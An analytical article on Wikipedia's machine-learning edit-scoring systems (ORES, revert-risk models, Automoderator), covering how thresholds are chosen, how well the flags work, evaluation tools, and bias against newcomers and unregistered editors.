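They do conflict over which features a model should use. Halfaker had decided that the damage model should not consider how other people had reacted to an editor, for example by posting warnings. "I don't want to look at rap sheets," he said. He thought this nearly doubled the number of edits patrollers had to review. At a threshold that catches 75% of the damage, reviewing a day's flagged edits on English Wikipedia takes about 28 hours, so by his estimate the decision accounts for about 14 of those hours.

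Leaving warnings out of the model was probably still the right decision. If a patroller wrongly reverts and warns someone, a model that counts warnings will give that person's next edit a higher damage score, which makes another revert more likely. But the model kept registration and account age as features, and these count against new and unregistered editors who have never done anything wrong.

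Halfaker also wanted people to be free to experiment with ORES, but in the case of PatruBOT, the Spanish bot that reverted too many good edits, that freedom conflicted with all five values. According to Smith and colleagues, the bot reverted any edit that the model rated as more likely damaging than not, and only 25% of the edits flagged at that setting were damaging.

To help people avoid such choices, Smith and colleagues suggested letting tool developers request a model by naming the kind of error they most want to avoid, but their examples are reversed. They define a false positive as a good edit that ORES predicts to be damaging, yet they recommend minimizing false negatives for a bot and false positives for a tool whose users check each edit. A bot built on that advice would catch as much vandalism as possible but revert many good edits.

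### ORES Explorer: trying out a threshold

Tool developers without training in machine learning found these terms just as confusing. *Wikipedia ORES Explorer* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reports that some used a threshold of 50% because it looked like the default. The researchers built a website where people could see what a threshold does before using it in a tool.

The site has four parts. An introduction explains how ORES scores edits and the different kinds of error. The Threshold Explorer shows each edit as a mark, arranged from left to right by score. The user drags a slider to see which edits the model would flag, which of those flags are wrong, and how the error rates change. A recommender suggests a threshold for a stated purpose. The last part compares the model's results for newcomers and experienced editors.

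Ten people tested the site, five from Wikipedia and five from outside, mostly designers. Ye and colleagues asked each to plan either a bot or a tool for human reviewers and to think aloud while choosing a threshold.

All ten participants correctly moved the slider to a higher threshold when asked to protect good edits, although some of those new to machine learning kept mixing up false positives and false negatives. The seven who planned a review tool chose a threshold of 0.48 on average, and the three who planned a bot chose 0.61.

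A bot needs a much higher threshold than that. In Halfaker's 2016 figures for English Wikipedia, even at a threshold of 0.75, only 43% of flagged edits were damaging, so a bot set to 0.61 would have reverted more good edits than bad ones. The model on the site was a copy trained for the study, and its scores may not match the 2016 ones exactly. Still, these participants had learned that a bot should be stricter, but not how strict it should be.

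The sample of edits on the site may be partly to blame. Ye and colleagues used equal numbers of damaging and harmless edits, because the damaging ones would otherwise have been hard to see. The balance also hides how much false alarms can outnumber correct flags. The English model with a precision of about 34% on live edits would have a precision of 94% on a balanced sample.

Seven of the ten participants prioritized accuracy, which surprised Ye and colleagues because accuracy is misleading when damage is rare. However, accuracy is a fairly sensible measure on a balanced sample, and one participant noticed that it had "a sweet spot".

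One tester, who designed for Huggle, warned that too many false alarms would tire reviewers until they stopped using a tool. This is a good objection to the preference Smith and colleagues had found for catching more damage, because reviewers who say in an interview that they accept low precision may still give up after an hour of opening harmless edits.

The part of the site about newcomers worked least well. Eight participants could easily see that the model treated the two groups differently, but seven thought this was natural. They tended to reason that newcomers make more mistakes, so a model should be harder on them. This confuses how well newcomers edit with how well the model judges their edits. The sample had equal numbers of damaging and harmless edits in each group, so newcomers got more false alarms because the model flagged more of their good edits, not because a larger share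 of their edits were bad.

Eight participants said they trusted the model more after using the site. Ye and colleagues count this in the site's favour, but the benefit is doubtful because most of them had just seen a bias against newcomers and accepted it. One participant's sense of "shared responsibility" with the model is more encouraging, since whoever sets a threshold chooses which mistakes the tool will make.

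### ORES-Inspect: looking for patterns of mistakes

ORES Explorer had only a small, fixed sample, so an editor who suspected that ORES misjudged a particular kind of edit could not investigate it there. Levonian, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *ORES-Inspect*, built a tool for that purpose. It covers the 35.6 million edits that people, as opposed to bots, made to English Wikipedia in 2019, along with the prediction ORES made for each edit at the time. An audit has four steps:

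1. **Filter.** The editor picks a group of edits, such as those by newcomers, those on short articles or those on pages about LGBT history.
2. **Focus.** The editor chooses one of two kinds of disagreement between ORES and the community. "Unexpected Reverts" are edits that ORES rated as harmless but somebody reverted. "Unexpected Consensus" covers edits that ORES rated as damaging but nobody reverted within a year.
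3. **Inspect.** The editor opens these edits one by one and labels each as damaging ("I would revert this") or not damaging.
4. **Discuss.** The editor looks at a summary of the labels and can take any pattern to the ORES developers.

Levonian and colleagues observe that most complaints about Wikipedia's models start with one bad prediction someone noticed while doing something else. Developers can't do much with a single case, and volunteers on Italian Wikipedia had to sort many cases by hand to find a pattern. ORES-Inspect is meant to help editors who suspect a pattern of errors count how often it occurs.

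Its makers claim that an editor who looks only at disagreements will find the model's errors much more often than one who opens edits at random. This is very likely true. In the 2020 figures for English Wikipedia, about 1.8% of unflagged edits are damaging, so an editor would have to open around 5,600 of them at random to find 100 that the model missed.

Levonian and colleagues call their tool a "technology probe", a working prototype for learning how people might use something. They do not claim to have found a bias in ORES, or to have shown that editors can audit it well with the tool. They planned to interview editors and publish audits later, but no results seem to have followed. The project's timeline in *wiki-ores-feedback*, its entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of research software, ends with the workshop presentation of June 2024.

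### How reverts can make a model look better than it is

ORES-Inspect leaves out every edit where the score matches the community's decision. But patrollers can see the flags when they decide what to revert, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that a flag makes a revert more likely. Some of these matches may therefore come from patrollers following the model.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are damaging. A model flags 100 edits, 40 of them damaging and 60 harmless, so its true precision is 40% and its true recall is 80%. Patrollers concentrate on the flagged edits and revert 36 of the 40 damaging ones. They also trust the colour highlighting a little too much and revert 12 of the 60 harmless ones. Few patrollers look at the unflagged edits, and they find only two of the ten damaging ones.

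| Edits | Reverted | Not reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and damaging | 36 | 4 |
| Flagged but harmless | 12 | 48 |
| Unflagged but damaging | 2 | 8 |
| Unflagged and harmless | 0 | 890 |

An auditor who treats every revert as proof of damage counts 50 damaging edits. The model flagged 48 of them, so its recall appears to be 96% instead of 80%, and its precision 48% instead of 40%. The auditor counts the 12 mistaken reverts as successes for the model and the eight damaging edits that nobody noticed as harmless.

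Now suppose the flags had been hidden. Patrollers open edits at random and revert 60% of the damaging ones and none of the harmless ones. They revert 24 of the 40 damaging edits that the model would have flagged and six of the ten it would have missed. Measured against these reverts, the same model has a recall of 80%, which is correct, and a precision of 24%, which is too low because patrollers overlooked a lot of damage. Reverts can make a model look worse as well as better. In this example, displaying the flags doubles the model's apparent precision, even though the model and the edits are the same.

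ORES-Inspect would correct some of these errors, because its users judge the edits themselves. In the example with visible flags, an editor who labelled all 52 cases of Unexpected Consensus and both Unexpected Reverts would find 48 of the 60 false alarms but only two of the ten misses. The editor would never see the 12 good edits that patrollers reverted after the model flagged them, which are probably the most harmful mistakes. To find those, editors would need a sample that includes edits where the score and the reverts agree, preferably judged by people who cannot see either.

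Reverts often do not match volunteers' own judgement of edits. In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the labels volunteers had given English Wikipedia edits in Wiki Labels with whether those edits were reverted. Excluding cases where the volunteer was unsure, the label and the outcome did not match for 660 of 3,897 edits, about one in six. Some of these were edits that a volunteer considered damaging but nobody had reverted.

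### Wikibench: labelling edits together

Labels from volunteers are a better standard than reverts, but Wiki Labels normally gave each edit to only one person, so nobody could tell whether other editors would have agreed. Kuo and colleagues interviewed eight Wikipedians who had used, built or tested such tools. The interviewees wanted to discuss labels with one another and see the whole dataset. They also disliked having to judge edits on a separate website when they were already judging edits on patrol.

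Kuo and colleagues then built Wikibench, which adds a small form to Wikipedia's diff page. A patroller who has just checked an edit can label it as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. The form also has fields for the patroller's confidence and a note.

Each edit in the dataset gets its own page with two kinds of label. An individual label can be changed only by the editor who gave it. The primary label is supposed to express the group's consensus. It starts as the first person's choice, and anyone can then change it or argue about it on a discussion page. The software does not count votes, because Wikipedia's rule is that polling does not replace discussion. Another page lists all the edits and can sort those with few labels or a lot of disagreement to the top.

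Twelve editors used Wikibench on English Wikipedia for a week in 2023 and labelled 757 edits. Of the edits they added while all 12 were active, 79% got labels from at least two people.

Participants soon disagreed about what "damaging" means. One editor had added links to a passage already full of them. Some participants thought this was damaging because it made the text harder to read, while another thought it was unnecessary but did no real damage. The original instructions defined the label only as whether an edit "causes damage to the article or not", which did not settle the question, so the participants wrote a longer definition. Under the new wording, an edit should be compared with the previous version of the page, not with the best edit someone could have made, and an edit that makes the page neither better nor worse is not damaging.

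That settles some cases, but editors can still disagree about whether an extra link makes a page worse. Wikibench records such disagreements. Conflicting labels probably mean that the edit is ambiguous if the editors were unsure, or that the editors have different standards if they were all confident. In one case where they were confident, an edit had split a link in two. Some participants objected that this broke a style guideline, and others replied that the guideline was optional and the new version read better. For most edits with several labels, participants agreed with confidence.

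Discussion can change minds for good reasons. One participant saw nothing wrong with a picture of a coffee product until an editor from Singapore explained that it contained a company logo and violated copyright. But another participant worried that less experienced editors might simply follow the "big guys", because everyone could see who had given each label.

To check the primary labels, Kuo and colleagues had the 12 participants relabel 90 edits that already had labels from Wiki Labels. The two sets of labels differed for 33 edits. Five other editors then discussed those 33 without seeing either set, and their conclusions matched the Wikibench labels more often than the older ones. This is decent evidence that discussion brings labels closer to what other experienced editors would decide. The researchers had deliberately chosen 60 of the 90 edits as likely to cause disagreement, so the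 result does not mean that a third of the older labels were wrong.

### A different winner under a different standard

Kuo and colleagues used the 757 edits to compare ORES with its intended replacement, the revert-risk model, which the Foundation had trained on past reverts. The Foundation's developers had reported that the new model predicted reverts better than ORES in almost all cases. But ORES agreed more closely with the editors' labels, giving a random damaging edit a higher score than a random harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for the revert-risk model.

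In one example, an editor had removed vandalism, and the vandal kept reverting the repair. ORES and the Wikibench participants classified the repair as harmless, while the revert-risk model predicted that it would be reverted. The revert-risk model was right and ORES was wrong if they are judged by whether the edit was reverted, but a patroller who reverted the repair because of the prediction would have helped the vandal.

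With 757 edits, a gap of five percentage points is probably not just chance, but there are other reasons for caution. Halfaker, who created ORES, co-wrote the Wikibench study. The participants mostly chose edits they came across while patrolling, and 61% of the primary labels were "damaging", compared with 3% or 4% of live edits. Some participants may have found these edits through filters that use ORES, or seen its colour highlighting before labelling them, which would favour ORES.

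An ordinary diff page also shows who made the edit, which Wiki Labels had hidden to reduce bias. If participants judged unregistered editors more harshly, they would have agreed more with a model that has the same bias. The comparison also uses only the primary labels, so misjudging an edit that divided the participants counts against a model as much as misjudging obvious vandalism.

The participants warned on the project's page that the edits in their data were not a representative sample of English Wikipedia and might be unsuitable for many purposes. Anyone who wanted to use the labels on Wikipedia outside the research project would first need a strong consensus from the community.

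## 2023 to 2026: The move to the revert-risk model

The Wikimedia Foundation had already stopped developing the ORES models when Kuo and colleagues published their comparison of the two models in 2024. In 2023 it moved the ORES models to new servers and began recommending revert-risk models instead. The server move was finished within months, but switching the recent-changes filters to the new models has taken years, and on many wikis the filters still depend on the old ones.

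### What the Foundation retired

The new servers belong to Lift Wing, the Foundation's system for hosting machine-learning models. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*, staff told the makers of a reviewing tool that all the ORES models were already running on Lift Wing, and offered the revert-risk models as a "more precise/performant alternative" to the damage and good-faith models.

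Programs that still used the old web address were served by a replacement interface called ores-legacy, which did not support feature injection or threshold queries. A program could still get an edit's damaging score, but it could no longer look up which threshold would catch 90% of the damage.

The recent-changes filters had relied on those queries. The settings that Wikimedia developers were checking in March 2023 still queried ORES for the threshold with the highest recall at a precision of 45%. Without the queries, the older filters presumably need stored thresholds. These do little harm while nobody retrains the models, because retraining was the main reason the thresholds kept going out of date. But anyone who retrained a model would have to work out new thresholds separately.

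### A different question

A revert-risk model estimates how likely other editors are to revert an edit. Wikimedia's model card, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, says the model should detect such edits whether or not the author meant well. One score therefore replaces two, and patrollers lose the separate estimate of intent that was meant to help them find well-meaning newcomers.

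Every wiki already has a record of its reverts, and ORES had used these records for its "basic support" models. The revert-risk models apply the same idea to many wikis at once, so nobody has to recruit volunteers to label thousands of edits in each language.

There are three of these models:

| Model | Where it works | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Language-agnostic | Any Wikipedia | Features that do not depend on the language, such as changes to links and references |
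| Multilingual | Wikipedias in 47 languages | The changed text as well, read by a language model |
| Wikidata | Wikidata | Changes to facts, turned into text for a language model |

The language-agnostic model can score edits to a new Wikipedia from its first day, but unlike the multilingual model, it can't distinguish an insult from a compliment of the same length. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* describes how the multilingual model's developers used masked language modelling, in which a model learns a language by predicting hidden words.

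The files for the Wikidata model show how a language model's reading becomes a score. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, it has the same architecture as the multilingual one:

1. Software separates the text that the edit adds, removes and changes.
2. A language model called BERT scores each piece.
3. The software takes the average and the highest score for each of the three groups.
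4. A second model combines these numbers with other information about the edit to estimate the risk of a revert.

Using both the average and the maximum makes sense because one obscene phrase in a long, otherwise decent addition hardly changes the average but raises the maximum a lot.

On Wikidata, the model also has to look up names, because the database refers to people and places by number. Engineers first gave it a fixed list of names, then had it fetch them from the live site, which raised the score of one test edit from 0.046 to 0.445. Reviewers may therefore be unable to reproduce an old score, even with the same model and edit.

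### More accurate at predicting what?

*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* reports that its model is more accurate than ORES and less biased against certain groups of contributors. If reverts were used to label edits as damaging, both claims depend on how fairly patrollers revert. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that, just below ORES's thresholds, patrollers reverted unregistered editors more often than registered editors with similar scores. If some of that difference is unfair, a model that learns the same bias will look accurate when tested against more reverts by the same patrollers.

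In early 2024, a participant in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters* listed using the multilingual model for anonymous edits as something the team probably had to do before release. This suggests that the language-agnostic model's scores may have been weaker for people without accounts. That would not be surprising, since a model that doesn't use the words in an edit has to rely more on other information about it.

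A better test uses labels from people who have examined the edits. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), the paper on the Wikidata model, includes such a test on a sample that experts labelled. According to the paper, the researchers tried only one language model, and the system may do worse in underrepresented languages. The published code could help vandals write edits that escape detection, but it lets the community audit the model.

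The paper responds to the risk of over-reliance by noting that human moderators make the final decision. This offers limited reassurance, because people also decided whether to revert the edits ORES flagged, and the revert rate still jumped at the thresholds.

### The argument of September 2023

Halfaker challenged the change on Wikimedia's technical mailing list. Albon (2023), from the Foundation's machine-learning team, quotes the exchange in a later reply.

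Halfaker had understood from the announcements that existing models and functions would survive the move. He now read that revert risk would replace the damage and good-faith models, and made three objections:

- The new model does not separate intentional from unintentional damage, although a large body of research explains why that distinction matters to how the wikis work.
- A revert is a poor sign of damage, and using it to guide patrolling can cause problems.
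- His preliminary results, then "in press", showed the new model doing significantly worse than the old ones for patrolling English Wikipedia.

He also asked whether the people who used the recent-changes filters had had a say. Luca Toscano, an engineer on the machine-learning team, answered that the team was keeping the old models available on Lift Wing but had decided not to develop them further. Toscano said the team had received almost no requests about them in nearly two years, and that the tool makers who had switched to revert risk were "very happy about the change".

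The lack of requests is weak evidence, because a reviewer who regularly uses the "Likely have problems" filter has no reason to contact the machine-learning team, or even to know which model is behind the filter. Tool makers' satisfaction is slightly better evidence, but they can't easily see what a model misses.

Toscano's other reasons were stronger. A small team could not look after hundreds of separate models, and most of the old ones had learned from data that was years old. He said that the team had never retrained them. (Halfaker had retrained some in 2016, but on the same labels, so this did nothing to keep them current.)

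Albon conceded that training a separate model for each wiki had "a lot of merit", because the training data comes from the community the model affects. But several years of work had produced such models for only about 33 of 330 wikis. If the Foundation built every new feature that way, it would soon have more than 3,000 models to maintain. Albon said the team wanted to host models that communities made, though it still had to work out how.

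Samuel Klein, another participant, suggested a single model that would predict damage, good faith and reverts separately. This would address Halfaker's objection about intent without creating hundreds of models. Volunteers would still have to label edits for damage and intent in many languages, which had been the hardest part of the old system to extend.

The two sides were partly arguing about different wikis. Halfaker's evidence came from English Wikipedia, which had a damage model trained on volunteers' labels. For nearly 300 wikis, the choice was between a model trained on reverts and no model. Covering those wikis is a very good reason to build the new model, but it doesn't show that English Wikipedia should switch to it.

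Halfaker's results may be those reported in *Wikibench*, where ORES matched editors' labels better than the revert-risk model did. This limited comparison supports his claim for English Wikipedia.

### One level at 0.95

During this argument, developers were preparing to add the new scores to the recent-changes page. In their first version, selecting the filter changed nothing, because the filter code was written for named levels such as "likelybad" and the new model supplied only a yes or no. They fixed this in January 2024.

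The team then had to choose the minimum score for flagging an edit. A staff member recommended starting "lightweight with one filter level at 0.95", as a decent balance between accuracy and coverage. Another asked whether scores from 0.5 to 0.95 should get a "may be" level, as in the older filters. The reply was a proposal for a single level called something like "Likely to be reverted".

A participant in the same discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator pointed out that the team could set a precision target for each wiki. The data already existed, but keeping the thresholds up to date might be hard, so the team chose one threshold for all wikis. It planned to start with wikis that had no ORES filters, where a new filter would not compete with seven old ones.

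The team was right that one level is easier to understand, but the same threshold gives different results on different wikis. In the 2025 analyses, the threshold needed to flag 15% of unreverted edits was 0.936 on Malayalam Wikipedia and 0.111 on Welsh Wikipedia. At 0.95, patrollers on Welsh Wikipedia would have seen very few flags.

The model estimates how likely editors are to revert an edit, which they do not only because of damage. The official help page, *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, also describes the score imprecisely, as how likely an edit is "to require reverting".

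### A false-positive target for each wiki

In spring 2025 Wikimedia went back to separate thresholds, this time with a target for the false-positive rate. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis* gives the method:

1. Collect about a year of scored edits from one wiki.
2. Remove duplicates and edits that were themselves reverts.
3. Mark each remaining edit according to whether anyone reverted it.
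4. Find the threshold at which the model flags 15% of the edits that nobody reverted.
5. Write that number into the wiki's settings.

The script handled 19 wikis in about 70 minutes, so the maintenance that had worried the team in 2024 was manageable. But the computer crashed when processing more than one month of English Wikipedia edits at a time, so the engineers had to analyse them in five monthly batches.

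Anyone can also use the published counts to work out how good the flags are. The table gives eight examples, including some from the larger analysis in Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*. The English figures come from Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate revertrisk threshold generation for enwiki*.

| Wikipedia | Threshold | Edits that someone reverted | Reverted edits that the model flags | Flagged edits that someone reverted |
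|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.77 to 0.87 | 7.8% | 70% | 28% |
| German | 0.560 | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Japanese | 0.781 | 2.7% | 56% | 9% |
| Turkish | 0.608 | 11.3% | 85% | 42% |
| Thai | 0.709 | 6.2% | 86% | 27% |
| Lithuanian | 0.352 | 4.5% | 97% | 23% |
| Hausa | 0.482 | 1.5% | 32% | 3% |
| Urdu | 0.260 | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |

All eight thresholds meet the same target, but their results differ widely. On Turkish Wikipedia, a patroller who opens five flagged edits can expect to find about two that other editors would revert. On Urdu Wikipedia, a patroller would have to open about 100 flagged edits to find one. The Urdu model is still useful in a sense, because finding one by opening edits at random would take about 530, but few volunteers will open 100 edits to find one.

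A false-positive target does not depend on how rare reverts are, so the filter flags about one in seven of the edits that nobody would revert, even on a wiki with almost no damage. The older precision targets would have prevented the Urdu result, but they might have left the wiki without a filter. A lower false-positive rate on Urdu Wikipedia would give patrollers a shorter list, but the filter would miss more of the few edits that need attention.

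Reverts are rare on Hausa Wikipedia, and the model is also weaker there. The filter flags 15% of all edits and catches 32% of those that someone reverted, only about twice as many as random selection would catch. Under the task's instructions, staff were to leave out wikis where the model had an unacceptable rate of false positives. But the method gives every wiki the same rate, so this test could not exclude any of them, and Wikimedia deployed the filter on Hausa Wikipedia along with the rest. A minimum recall would have been a more useful test.

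The numbers for the smallest wikis are based on too few edits to mean much. The Pali threshold comes from 92 edits. Editors reverted three of them, and the model flagged none of those three. The Tahitian Wikipedia sample had 83 edits, and the threshold flagged 29% of the unreverted ones instead of 15%.

On English Wikipedia, the threshold was between 0.86 and 0.87 in the first three batches and between 0.77 and 0.78 in the last two. The engineers called the variation small and used the average, 0.831. The drop looks more like a sudden change in early March 2025 than random variation. If the lower level persisted, 0.831 is stricter than intended, so the filter flags fewer good edits but misses more bad ones.

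At the monthly thresholds, the model flagged about 19,000 English edits a day. Reviewing them at 10 a minute would take 32 hours, a little more than the 28 hours for the ORES setting that catches 75% of the damage. The recall figures are not comparable because volunteers judged the ORES test edits, while the new analysis counts reverts, including those resulting from disagreements.

### What the test leaves out

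The analysis counts a flagged edit as a false alarm if nobody restored an identical earlier version of the page. Some of those edits were damaging but went unnoticed or were repaired by hand, so the real precision could be higher than the figure in the table. Mistaken reverts inflate the figure, because they count as correct predictions.

The analysis also excludes administrators' edits and all edits that undo other edits. It therefore misses a fault that the *Wikibench* participants found, in which the revert-risk model flagged the repair of a vandalised page. Patrollers can still see such flags in recent changes, but the tests can't measure how often.

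Some wikis use Automoderator, the Foundation's software that automatically reverts edits based on their revert-risk score. The database query records which reverts Automoderator made but does not exclude them. If the later steps keep them too, reverts that the model caused will count as correct predictions.

### Which wikis have which filters

Indonesian Wikipedia was the first wiki in the 2025 rollout. Engineers turned off the damage and good-faith models in its settings and turned on the revert-risk model. The filters went live on 28 May.

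Patrollers would have found few edits in the filter at first, and the list would have grown as new edits were scored. When engineers ran a script to score recent edits, Indonesian Wikipedia had 491,720 entries in its recent-changes table but only 4,777 scores, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Install ORES extension on idwiki*. The number was probably low because the script stopped after 5,000 edits, as it did in a similar run on Thai Wikipedia.

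Some descriptions also lacked translations. An engineer assembled the Indonesian ones from machine-translation suggestions. For a later group of wikis, the plan was to translate the text after release, so patrollers on some of those wikis may not have had a description in their own language at first.

All 19 wikis had the filter by the end of June 2025. The selection in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify highest impact wikis to deploy recent changes revert risk language agnostic* favoured medium-sized wikis with 10 to 50 active administrators. A separate request was to extend the filters to every wiki except Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's media library. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, a colleague asked how this fitted the year's goals, and the proposer knew of no matching goal. He suggested covering only the ten largest Wikipedias, which would be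 less work and still reach more people.

Planning for a wider rollout began later that year, when another project needed it. Engineers calculated thresholds and prepared settings for more than 200 Wikipedias that lacked the older models, including the German and Japanese editions and some of the smallest. The thresholds take effect only once someone turns on the model and the filter on each wiki. The engineers proposed doing this four or five wikis at a time, which would take at least 40 rounds.

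| Wikis | Model behind the filters | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Wikis with ORES models, such as English and Polish Wikipedia | Damage and good faith | Several levels, chosen for each wiki |
| Indonesian Wikipedia and 19 others, from 2025 | Language-agnostic revert risk | One level, 15% false positives |
| Thai Wikipedia, from December 2025 | Language-agnostic revert risk | One level, at 0.708 |
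| More than 150 other Wikipedias, in the rollout plan | Language-agnostic revert risk | One level, inactive until switched on |

Some wikis fit two rows of the table. Turkish Wikipedia, one of the 19, already had the ORES extension. English Wikipedia has had a revert-risk threshold in its settings since August 2025, but the threshold alone does not replace its older filters. In November 2025, a developer who looked after the databases had no objection to adding Thai Wikipedia, "specially since it's not enwiki or dewiki/frwiki" (the English, German and French Wikipedias).

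The models are more widely available than the filters. By July 2026, each of the three revert-risk models had a stream of live scores, or was about to get one, so that other programs could use the predictions without requesting each one. According to the discussion in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*, the language-agnostic and multilingual models cover some of the same wikis, so they have separate streams to prevent a program from receiving two different scores for one edit.

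### The moderator dashboard

The extra wikis were needed for a personal dashboard for moderators. Its "Recent Activity" module shows edits that the revert-risk model flags, so volunteers can start reviewing without choosing any filters. This could help people who would never find the filter menu, but the module lacks some of the menu's options, such as a wider filter level or a search for good-faith mistakes.

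Thai Wikipedia was one of the test sites. When engineers ran the model on its first 5,000 edits, it could not score 187 of them, or nearly 4%. Many of these edits may have created new pages, since the model compares each version with the one before it and a new page has no earlier version. If so, patrollers who rely on the filter will not see the first version of a new article, however bad it is.

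The module at first left out edits that someone had already reverted, but it could still show the reverts themselves. Volunteers could open an edit on the list and find that it was another patroller's repair. In January 2026, developers changed the module to leave out undos and rollbacks, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Prevent edits which are rollbacks or undos from showing up*.

The Foundation expected people who used the moderation dashboard to patrol more edits than people without access to it, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis*. The plan records no result, and the comparison would be hard to interpret anyway because people who choose to use the dashboard are probably already keener patrollers. A fair test would compare everyone who was offered the dashboard with a similar group who was not.

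A higher count also would not show whether the decisions were good. Flags can make patrollers more likely to revert, so Wikimedia would need to check a sample of the decisions as well as count them.

Some wikis also have too few editors for any list to help much. The same plan compares Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, which has 26 active editors and about 109,000 edits a month, with Thai Wikipedia, which has 354 active editors and about 42,000 edits a month. That is roughly 4,200 edits per active editor on Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia and 120 on Thai Wikipedia. If a filter flagged 15% of the Egyptian Arabic edits, each active editor would have about 630 to review every month.

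### Automoderator

Automoderator reverts edits without waiting for a reviewer. Wikimedia Design explains that patrollers and administrators spend a lot of time on edits that anyone would agree to undo. The tool was meant to let communities automate those reverts, under settings they control. Albon expected Automoderator to use the language-agnostic model, which would make it available to hundreds of wikis.

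By default, Automoderator reverts edits that score above 0.99, according to MediaWiki. Revert-risk scores are no more reliable as probabilities than ORES scores were, so this threshold can't be read as an error rate of 1%. On Malayalam Wikipedia, editors reverted only 17% of the edits that scored above 0.936. If the scores were true probabilities, the share would have been more than 93%.

The edits above 0.99 are probably much worse on average than those just above 0.936, but the score alone can't show how much worse. A threshold that is safe on a heavily vandalised wiki may also produce too many wrong reverts on a wiki with little vandalism. Suppose a community wants 95% of Automoderator's reverts to be right and is content for it to catch a tenth of the edits that people would revert. On English Wikipedia, where people revert 7.8% of edits, the bot could revert no more than one good edit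 in about 2,200. On Urdu Wikipedia, where they revert 0.19%, the limit would be one in about 100,000.

A threshold of 0.99 is a cautious starting point, but each community needs to test it on its own edits, preferably before Automoderator starts reverting edits there.

The revert-risk score can also affect an edit before it appears on the page. In 2025, Wikimedia developers made the score available to AbuseFilter, software that checks edits against a wiki's own rules as people try to save them. A community could write a rule that warns someone whose edit has a high score, or one that blocks the edit, leaving no revert for another editor to notice and challenge. The developers left the integration off by default.

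The Wikimedia Foundation's design guide, *Writing for machine-assisted experiences*, does not require a label on a machine-made flag. Editors need a disclaimer only if the flag leads to a required change or an automatic action. For automated measures against abuse, the guide calls for clear disclosure and a way to give feedback. Treating flags and automatic actions differently seems sensible, although it assumes that a flag has little effect by itself.

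### When the scores stop

With everything on Lift Wing, the Foundation no longer has to run a separate service for edit scores, but a fault in one place can now affect several tools. On 23 February 2026, filtering stopped working on recent changes. Wikimedia Phabricator links this to two other faults in the same incident: slow answers to ORES requests and a missing model for Edit Check, a feature that advises people while they write. Staff later marked all three as resolved.

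Patrollers could still open the unfiltered list during the outage, as they had before 2015. A partial failure is more dangerous. If new scores stop arriving while old ones remain in the database, a filtered list stops getting new entries, and a patroller may think that there are few edits to review.

The newer models also need more expensive computers. The Wikidata revert-risk model runs on graphics processors, and Wikimedia had few of them. The model returns half of its scores in less than 0.4 seconds. After engineers started its score stream in July 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service, reported slower responses. The engineers limited the stream to fewer simultaneous requests and added a third copy of the model. When they closed the task on 6 August, response times were returning to their earlier level.

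Wikimedia Enterprise had asked for the Wikidata model because it wanted the scores for a new product. Patrollers are now one of several groups of users, and they may benefit from the extra investment. The model's developers recommend retraining it every month, or at least once a year, which would be a big improvement on the old models, provided somebody also recalculates the thresholds.

### Temporary accounts

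Patrollers also now see a temporary account name in place of an unregistered editor's IP address, which Wikipedia used to show to everyone. The automatic name consists of a tilde, the year and a number. English Wikipedia switched to these accounts in November 2025. Each account depends on a cookie in the person's browser and lasts for up to 90 days. Administrators and some experienced editors can still look up the IP address.

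Temporary accounts protect people's privacy, but a patroller can still tell at a glance that someone has no permanent account, which De Laat wanted patrolling tools to hide. They make it easier to follow one person whose IP address changes during the day, but harder to recognise someone who clears their cookies and starts again. Most patrollers also can no longer use clues from the IP address, such as whether it belongs to a school.

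Temporary accounts could also affect the scores, because the software behind the ORES models treats an editor as unregistered if the user ID is 0, and each temporary account has its own ID. Unless developers have adapted that feature, the old damage model now classifies their users as newly registered, which probably gives some of their edits lower scores.

The English revert-risk threshold is also based on edits from before the switch, the latest from early May 2025. If the new accounts change how the model scores unregistered editors' edits, the share of good edits that the filter flags may no longer be 15%. Engineers would have to repeat the analysis with newer edits to find out.
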